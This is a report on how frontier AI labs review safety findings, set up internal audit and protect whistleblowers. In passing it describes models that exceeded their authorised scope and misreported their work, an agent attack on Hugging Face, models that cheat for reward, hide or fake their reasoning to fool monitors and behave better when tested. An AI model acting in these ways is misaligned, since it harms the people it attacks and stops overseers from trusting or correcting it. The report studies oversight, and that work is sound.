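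The best example of a review that worked is OpenAI's review of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive in tests than the previous model, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

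The testers found a problem that would be easy to play down, because whether a model stays "within scope" is partly a matter of judgement. A review group that wanted the launch could have called the results good enough. Instead, the finding reached people who could cancel the launch, and they did. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) says OpenAI deserves credit for this, but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make such a decision.

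OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The company already had a flagship model to sell. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but that poses a small risk of disaster to everyone else. The public accounts start with the result and don't show whether anyone argued for the launch or whether the testers had to fight to be heard.

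Jain said that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users and also wants development to be safe internally. But a decision not to release a model doesn't by itself settle whether employees should keep using it. The research model behind the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

### The November report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions. These people said that researchers hadn't yet found technical ways to control the most advanced systems. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Infobae added that a third option under discussion was to keep future models for internal use.

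The sources described two problems. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to watch for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning, but the newest models show less of it and sometimes give false reasons that satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI had claimed in August that its new system for monitoring this reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If models are learning to hide their reasoning, the system may be less useful next time.

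The New Voice of Ukraine describes a related worry, that models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes a reassuring result harder to interpret. An honest reviewer might think that passing proves little, but a colleague who wants to launch the model can still point out that it passed.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, some employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and that they feared their leaders would choose profits over safety. This is a fear about what executives will do, not an account of a finding that executives suppressed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios didn't name the employees or include any response from executives to that allegation. Amodei had made his promise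 not to bend to business pressure five days earlier.

Both companies did respond on the wider question. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which supports the critics' case to some extent. It also said it may slow down or hold a model back even if doing so harms its own interests. As an example, it said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. On 18 November, it had written that it now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

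Axios had more than two dozen sources from two rival companies, which is a lot for a report of this kind. But colleagues who talk every day will have heard many of the same stories, so these aren't two dozen independent witnesses. Other outlets' articles about the report add almost no evidence because they repeat the same interviews. Still, Axios is unlikely to have found so many worried people if only a handful existed.

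The report is good evidence of serious disagreement between staff and management, and among the staff. The companies' replies show that their leaders knew about the concerns, so nobody seems to have hidden the general problem from them. The public, however, had no way of knowing how well researchers could control unreleased models. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Neither company had announced by then that it would stop releasing new models.

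### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Outsiders can't work out how often internal review fails by counting these cases, because they see only some of the failures and successes and don't know what share of either they see.

Any count of suppressed findings leaves out those that were suppressed successfully. The warnings of May and June came to light because the agents later attacked another company, which noticed and said so. If the agents had given up on 10 July, the decision to let the test continue would probably have remained an entry in an internal log. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Without the publicity about Hugging Face, they might have taken longer to find or announce those incidents.

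Successful reviews are often just as hard to see, because labs rarely announce that a tester reported a problem and developers fixed it within days. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI had planned to release it within weeks and a newspaper found out that the plan had changed. A lab also has a reason to publicise a success when people are questioning its safety record.

Suppose the public knows of four failures and four successes. If these are a share *a* of all failures and a share *b* of all successes, the true numbers are 4/*a* and 4/*b*. The table uses invented values to show how much the failure rate depends on *a* and *b*.

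| Failures that become public | Successes that become public | True failures | True successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 80 | 8 | 91% |

The public record is the same in all three rows, so the known cases won't settle a disagreement between someone who trusts the labs, and might believe the first row, and someone who distrusts them, and might believe the last.

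More cases of the same kind wouldn't settle the question either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. That figure leaves out anyone who left quietly or who had the same concerns and stayed. The public warnings of 2026 don't prove that reviews got worse that year, because staff may have become less afraid to talk or journalists may have asked more often.

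Single cases can still show that something is possible. The Hugging Face reports show that a warning can fail to reach the right people without any sign of a cover-up, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a bad test result can stop a launch. Estimating how often either happens would require tracing what became of a random sample of findings, including those that caused no trouble. The researchers in Gujarat could do something similar with pollution readings, but outsiders have no such sample from an AI lab.

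## How can a lab make its own reviewers more independent?

A lab that wants honest findings can change whom its reviewers answer to, how it pays them and what happens to their evidence. A common starting point is the three lines model, a scheme from banking and aviation that Schuett proposes for AI companies.

### The three lines model

The people who build and sell a product are the first line, and they manage its risks. The second line is the specialists who support and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks both groups. Internal audit reports to the board, while the first two lines report to management.

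At an AI lab, the head of development would be in the first line. The tester who recorded the overnight break-in should be in the second, along with advisers such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But a tester who spends most of her time helping to train the model belongs in the first line, whatever her title. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decisions about risk or advises and challenges the people who do. The difference matters because someone who has approved a launch can't also give the board an independent opinion of it.

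Schuett would give the specialists' role mainly to a risk management team and a legal team. He is wary of giving it to safety or policy teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. But leaving those teams out would exclude most of the people who know enough to challenge a developer about what a model can do.

An internal auditor might compare the tester's log with the write-up, ask the team lead why the break-in is in an appendix, and tell the board how far it can trust write-ups like it. He would not normally decide whether the model can launch.

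The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence about internal audit on its own. In a study of German multinationals, for example, managers perceived a larger fall in risk in units that auditors had examined than in units they hadn't, but the study didn't measure whether audits prevented accidents.

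Critics of this arrangement say that the specialists often either work so closely with the builders that they become as willing to take risks, or know too little to challenge them. A lab will find it hard to avoid both problems, because the best way to learn what a model can do is to work with the people who built it.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that somebody at a lab needs to check whether its safety work is any good. Public information suggests that none of the leading developers had an internal audit unit when he wrote.

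Auditors could examine how the lab chooses its tests and ask other developers what they test for, in case the lab has avoided an awkward subject. They could sit in when developers discuss test results, and object if anyone plays down a bad one. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how informative the tests are. Auditors with enough technical skill could test whether a model hides its abilities.

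Auditors could also find out whether staff take the lab's safety framework seriously or treat it as a formality. Pausing a launch costs so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide their safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see how people reach that conclusion.

The board would benefit too, because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. If the executive in charge of risk tells them that a model is safe, the head of audit can tell them whether the method behind that claim is sound.

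Schuett concedes that auditors would slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He argues that a delay can be in a company's interest, and cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is only partly reassuring, because investors could see Bard's mistakes but may never learn that a lab took a small chance of a disaster.

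Schuett also concedes that senior managers can capture internal auditors, because they often find informal ways to influence people who officially report to the board. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of audit may still be able to leave him out of meetings or tell directors that he is difficult. Schuett therefore wants labs to use outside auditors as well.

Finally, an audit unit needs expertise in both AI and auditing, and few people have both. An experienced auditor who is new to AI would notice a missing signature on the write-up, but might not notice that the tester had attempted the break-in only once. A former tester would notice that, but she might be checking her friends' work. Schuett recommends that labs hire both kinds of people and train them in what they lack.

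He concludes that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. That seems reasonable for a lab whose board wants accurate information, but he argues from experience in other industries because no leading lab had an audit unit for him to study.

### Setting up an audit unit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what auditors should examine, whom to hire, how often to audit, and which secrets to share.

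Auditors can examine the AI model, the systems around it, or how people make decisions. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is the most expensive option, and the results go out of date quickly as the model changes and people find new ways around its safeguards. Checks on systems such as access controls, monitoring and incident response stay useful for longer. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, such a check might have shown that news of the agents' message board wasn't reaching the people in charge.

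Checking how people make decisions takes the least effort, because auditors can rely mostly on interviews and documents. But a company can have good procedures and still fail to follow them. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but it didn't fix security flaws it already knew about. An auditor who wants to detect softened findings has to look at both the decision and the evidence behind it.

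A lab can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the organisation and can see its secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may object that the lab is reviewing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and knows how to run an audit. But it would need access to very sensitive information and might hope to sell the lab other services. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first company Anthropic chose to place evaluators inside the lab, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

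Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed and can keep the most sensitive material in-house. A lab could also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with an outside firm in 2018, then split the work between the firm and its own staff, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure from the research group Epoch AI that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three of them. They suggest auditing the fastest-changing areas more often, especially after an incident, and adding one-off reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even these reviews are far too slow to settle a dispute about a launch due in days. Frequent audits also take time from the same testers the lab wants to spend longer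 looking for dangers.

Software could check some things continuously, for instance whether every test on the plan has produced a log. This would save the testers time, but somebody would have to check the software. It also wouldn't help if a tester had left an awkward test off the plan.

The conclusions auditors can reach depend on the evidence they can see. They could learn from an organisation chart who should have heard about the break-in, and from the testing manual what the tester should have done. They would need interviews and internal messages to find out what people actually did, and the log to see what the model did. If the lab keeps the log from them, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

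Logs of successful attacks are dangerous to share, but a lab can let auditors read them in a secure room, for a limited time, while recording what they open. OpenAI gave the research group Apollo Research this kind of restricted access to the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

Labs may need to make these choices soon. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make somebody responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or a similar body, but they can decide who does the assessment.

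### Six measures and the pressures they reduce

An audit unit can find problems, but a lab also has to reduce the pressures on its reviewers. No single change can do this, because shareholdings, favours and sincere bias need different remedies. The arguments for the six measures below come from economic models and other industries, not from trials at AI labs.

A lab could pay reviewers in cash, or let them exchange their shares for a broad investment fund, so that a delayed launch would cost them nothing. In the earlier example, this cut the reward needed to get an honest report from the tester from 60 to 40. Most of the temptation remained because it came from the development team's favours.

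Paying reviewers fairly without giving them stock would be expensive. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold so much stock that either company would lose good reviewers to its development team if it offered them only an ordinary salary. Reviewers without stock would also lose their financial reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, though that reason is already weak for rare dangers.

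**Appointment and dismissal by the board.** A board can't hire every tester, but it could appoint the heads of testing and audit, set their budgets and require its own consent before anyone dismisses them. This would stop the head of development from dropping a tester who brings bad news. The head of testing would also need control over the testers' pay and promotion. Boeing gave its certifiers a separate reporting line, but decisions about salaries and furloughs could still hurt them.

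The drawback is that part-time directors don't know who is good at testing AI models. They may simply accept the chief executive's candidate, or be slow to remove someone who is bad at the job.

Rotating reviewers between development teams gives them less time to build up friendships and exchange favours, but the lab loses some of the knowledge they have gained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester who has worked with a team for years discovers 90% of the dangers in its models and reports 70% of those, so the lab hears about 63%. If a newcomer would discover 60% and report 95% of those, the lab would hear about 57%, and rotation would make things slightly worse. But if the experienced tester reported only half of what she found, the lab would hear about 45%, and rotation would help.

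A lab could keep more of that knowledge by moving a cyberattack tester to a different development team but leaving her in charge of cyberattack tests. That won't work if only three people can do those tests and they already know everyone.

The lab could also make reviewers wait a year before they join a team they have reviewed. Reviewers would then have less reason to please the head of development in the hope of a job, but some ambitious people would turn down a reviewing job on those terms. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar cooling-off period for auditors who come from a lab's technical or safety teams, so that they don't check controls they recently helped design.

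A lab could let the tester attach a written dissent, which nobody else may edit, to the recommendation that goes to the board. Her team lead then couldn't soften her warning, and it would reach the board intact however many managers stood in between. Anthropic already sends the board its employees' criticism of a Risk Report, but normally after the decision. The dissent would be more useful if directors had to read it before the launch.

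Directors might receive dozens of trivial objections, some from people who only want to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. The company's lawyers may also discourage staff from putting worries in writing, because a court could later demand the documents. And a written objection would have the tester's name on it, so it wouldn't help a tester who was too frightened to speak.

The lab could store every test log where neither the testers nor the developers can change it, and link to the log from the summary of results. A tester who had logged a break-in then couldn't delete it, and her lead would have to consider that someone might compare the log with the summary.

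But somebody has to make that comparison. If the lab runs 50 tests and an auditor checks ten logs at random, the chance that he checks the log of the break-in is 20%. In the earlier example, the tester reported without a reward only if the chance of exposure was at least 70%, which would mean checking 35 logs. Software that flagged every successful attack could direct the auditor to the right logs. The main drawback is the security risk, since a complete collection of successful attacks would be very valuable to a thief.

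**Fixing criteria before testing** is the best protection on the list against sincere bias. If the lab decides in advance that breaking into three of ten named servers counts as "many", a reviewer can't persuade herself afterwards that three is only a few. Labs have mostly avoided this kind of precision. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

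Google DeepMind made its framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. An earlier version gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while the next version has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

A fixed rule can also be wrong. The model might break into only two of the ten servers, but use a method that would work on thousands of others. The lab could let reviewers treat a result as more serious than the rule requires, and make anyone who wants to treat it as less serious explain why to the board. But the development team may press for a rule that is easy to pass, or train the model to pass on those ten servers. A clear threshold for stopping a launch also gives the team more reason to hide a result that crosses it.

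### How the labs' safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The median score was 20%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each point would have scored 75%.

That gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks. One likely reason is that labs have been slow to adopt existing arrangements. Nobody knows exactly how to measure the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster, but banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

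The table shows the scores of five companies, including G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

| | Governance overall | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 75% |

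OpenAI scored well for its board committee, but its framework didn't mention internal auditors who could tell the committee what to ask about. Anthropic had promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, but had no board committee dedicated to risk. Google DeepMind scored only 12% for governance overall, and Meta 15%.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for risk culture, which covers how much staff think about risk in their daily work. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

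A high score for speaking up doesn't show that a frightened employee would use an anonymous channel. The scores also can't resolve disputes about how a lab behaves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A low score would not prove that allegation.

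### What has changed since

Anthropic has since created a safety and risk committee on its board. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither man founded Anthropic, so the committee is a better audience for an unwelcome finding than the two executives who decide about risk. But both men have other careers, so they will still need somebody inside the lab to tell them what to look at.

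On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that closely resembles the three lines model. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

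If OpenAI does this properly, it will fill the gap that led to its 0% for internal audit. But the accord is voluntary. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. Neither account mentions a rule on who appoints, pays or dismisses the internal team. A company could therefore meet the accord's terms with a team whose bonuses depend on the chief executive.

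### If the board also wants the launch

Most of these measures send information or power to the board, so they depend on directors who want to hear about dangers. Some directors could lose a lot of money from a delay. According to Financial Express, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, had about 241 million shares at the end of September 2026, a figure that may include some options. They would be worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, so a delay that lowered the price by 2% would cost her about $400 million on paper.

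Anthropic has tried to deal with this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can replace the directors they elected but can't dismiss the chief executive directly. According to thezvi, the founders and employees, who own many of the shares, can together overrule the trust.

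Even directors willing to act may not succeed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still disagree about what happened, and that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

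The dispute was about a chief executive rather than a test result, and staff would probably accept a delayed launch more easily than the loss of their leader. Still, a board that wants to stop a launch may face opposition from thousands of employees whose shares would lose value.

If the directors themselves would rather launch, letting them appoint the head of audit or read the tester's objections does little good, because they can choose someone agreeable and ignore the objections. Protected logs and fixed criteria would still be of some use, because a court or a later board could compare what the directors knew with what they did. Directors who expect that comparison have a reason to be careful, even if they don't want to hear the objections.

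A lab could go further and require its head of audit to tell a regulator if the board ignores a serious finding for, say, 14 days. A board determined to launch would be unlikely to agree to such a rule, so lawmakers would probably have to impose it.

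## Do whistleblowing channels and laws protect insiders who report?

A tester who thinks her lab has covered up the overnight break-in can report it to a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper. How well the law protects her depends on whom she tells, what her job is, and whether anyone has broken a rule.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

There is little systematic evidence about what happens to insiders who report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers to work out what a government office for AI whistleblowers would need. They picked the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American campaign group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, before any AI lab had a safety framework, and cover 15 industries. The most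 common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations.

At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. Half of them first raised the problem internally, while the rest went straight to someone outside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside the organisation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

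Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation, including harassment, unfair dismissal and, for at least four people, death threats.

Of 30 whistleblowers, reporting clearly damaged the careers of 13 (43%). The sources were unclear about another four, so the share could be as high as 57%. Reporting helped at least 17%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed wrongdoing by an American energy company, received $2.5 million from the settlement as part of her fee and went on to work as a clean-water campaigner.

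### What famous cases leave out

Beri and Baker think their 13% is probably too low, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The true share could be much higher. If half of all whistleblowers stayed anonymous, but those who gave their names were 6.5 times as likely to be listed, only 13% of those listed would be anonymous. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

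The figure for damaged careers has the same problem and could be too high or too low. A dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, so the lists may leave out people who reported something and kept working as before. They also leave out people whose employers forced them out before anyone heard their story.

Every whistleblower in the sample succeeded in drawing attention to the wrongdoing, and the sample includes nobody who saw a problem and kept quiet, so we can't learn from it what makes people speak up. For example, at least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but many of their silent colleagues may have felt just as strongly. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and point out that some of their results match other research, such as an earlier study that also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent bodies over time.

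So the tester can't treat 43% to 57% as the chance that reporting would harm her own career. The study does show that people who report under their own names often suffer for it, and that they often try an internal channel before going elsewhere.

### Reporting inside the labs

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large labs to give employees who deal with catastrophic risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. The lab must update the person who reported on its investigation every month. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though those accused in a report need not be shown it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all large enough to be covered, either alone or through their parent companies.

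This lets the tester bypass her team lead, but a quarterly summary won't reach the directors before a launch on Friday. Anonymity may not protect her much either if only three people have seen the log.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy, published in 2024, describes a hotline for anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The board route is important because the officer and the chief executive are the two people who decide whether the company's plans go ahead. A complaint about the chief executive would still go to the officer first. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

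In its 2025 framework, xAI said its staff could tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A disaster that a model might cause next year may not count as imminent. Meta and Google have company-wide codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. As listed companies, they must also let employees complain anonymously to the board's audit committee about accounting and auditing, and Anthropic has had the same duty since its listing. That channel bypasses management, but lawmakers designed it to deal with false accounts, not dangerous models.

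Labs don't appear to publish how many people use these channels or what happens to their reports, so outsiders can't compare how well the channels work. SB 53 should help a little, because from 2027 it requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports that reach the state. The summary won't cover reports that stay inside a lab.

A contract can remove some of the protection a whistleblowing channel offers. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over the company's military work drew attention to a clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, had already complained about the clause through a formal disclosure in September, and that nothing changed.

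Within weeks of the clause appearing in the news, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave. Google also removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. British law already makes such a clause void if it would stop a legally protected report, but one employee feared that it would silence colleagues anyway. A tester who isn't sure whether a clause is enforceable has to risk a lawsuit to find out.

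### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then wrote an open letter to the company's directors and safety committees, asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They also warned that their dismissal could discourage other staff from speaking openly.

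OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

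Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI gave no details of the further breach. A lab has to protect its secrets, and some of them, such as a working method for breaking into servers, would be dangerous if they leaked. But a manager who wanted to get rid of a critic would also look for a broken confidentiality rule, since it offers a reason for dismissal unrelated to the criticism. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the case exposes the risks of letting labs regulate themselves, though he isn't a neutral observer because he helps AI whistleblowers. Whoever is right, labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

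OpenAI had been in a similar dispute that January, when it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will draw their own conclusions. This makes the burden of proof one of the most important parts of a whistleblower law.

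### The law in December 2026

The table compares the Californian law, the European Union's whistleblower directive as it applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and a bill that the US Congress has not passed.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | For the AI Act, since August 2026 | No |
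| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | Current and former workers, contractors and their staff, job applicants and some others | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond appropriately to a specific and substantial danger |
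| Who can receive it | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
| What the reporter can get | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and temporary protection, under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |

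SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. A tester qualifies because assessing risk is her job, but a developer who happens to see the log may not, and a contractor does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defined roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

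The law's rules on proof are more favorable to the tester. She only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, even if there were other reasons. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the three OpenAI researchers had made reports that SB 53 protects and could show that those reports contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to convince a court that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.

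The EU's rules cover much more of a lab's network of contractors, but they protect only reports of lawbreaking. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the AI Act also gives people a right to complain to the national authorities that enforce it. Under the directive, a worker can go to the authorities without first reporting to the company. She can go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if she has good reason to think the danger is imminent. Once she shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, her employer has to prove that it had another reason.

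Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and 22 groups back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

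In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several gaps. One is that back pay may not cover what a dismissed employee loses. As an invented example, suppose a lab dismisses a tester who has a salary of $300,000 and $2 million of shares she hasn't yet earned. If she takes a year to win her case, double back pay gives her $600,000, but it's unclear whether she also gets the shares, because courts haven't settled how to treat them. The bill also doesn't protect a foreign employee's visa, and losing it could mean having to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise.

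Congress could also weaken the Californian protections. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic AI risks introduced in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) with its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. By 1 December, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

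According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a separate draft bill that Anthropic circulated would stop states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans and tests. Either bill could affect whistleblowers even if it left SB 53's retaliation section unchanged. SB 53 protects people who report breaches of its publication rules, and they would have no such breaches to report if Congress abolished those rules.

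### A softened result that may be legal

The tester now believes her lab has played down the break-in. Her team lead called it a one-off and moved it to an appendix, the executives approved the launch, and the model goes out on Friday. No law forbids a lab from building a model that can break into servers, and her lead may sincerely think the break-in was a fluke.

Many whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports that her company released a model without following its own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues found that existing protections mostly cover breaches of the law, and they suggested that lawmakers protect people who report risks in good faith. SB 53, which California passed a few months later, provides some of that protection.

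The law gives her two possible arguments. The first is that the model is a specific and substantial danger. She doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to a catastrophe of the kind the law describes. A single break-in on a test server is weak evidence of that. Her argument is much stronger if she can show that the same method works on software that hospitals and power companies use.

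Her second argument is that the softening itself broke the law. SB 53 forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and large labs must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If the lab claims in the summary that the model can't break into well-defended systems, but the log shows that it did, she has reasonable cause to report a breach. She also has reasonable cause if her lab's published framework required a repeat test that nobody ran. But while the softened result appears only in an internal write-up, the lab hasn't published a misleading statement about it, so before Friday she may have to rely on her first argument.

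She can take either argument to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone senior inside the lab, but SB 53 doesn't protect a report to a newspaper. She should also be careful about what she takes with her. Federal law protects people who give trade secrets to the government or a lawyer in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of the law. That would probably cover her if she hands over the log to support her second argument, but her position is less certain if she has only the first.

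Her protection would depend on her job and location. If she were one of the developers, SB 53 might not cover her at all. At Google DeepMind's London office, she would be better protected if she reported a danger that broke no law, because British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to health or safety. She would also be better protected in Paris, because French law goes further than the EU directive and protects reports of a threat to the public interest. In an EU country that protects only what the directive requires, she would have to link the softened result to a breach of the AI Act. She could probably do that, since the Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company whose staff hide a dangerous result from it is hardly doing that.

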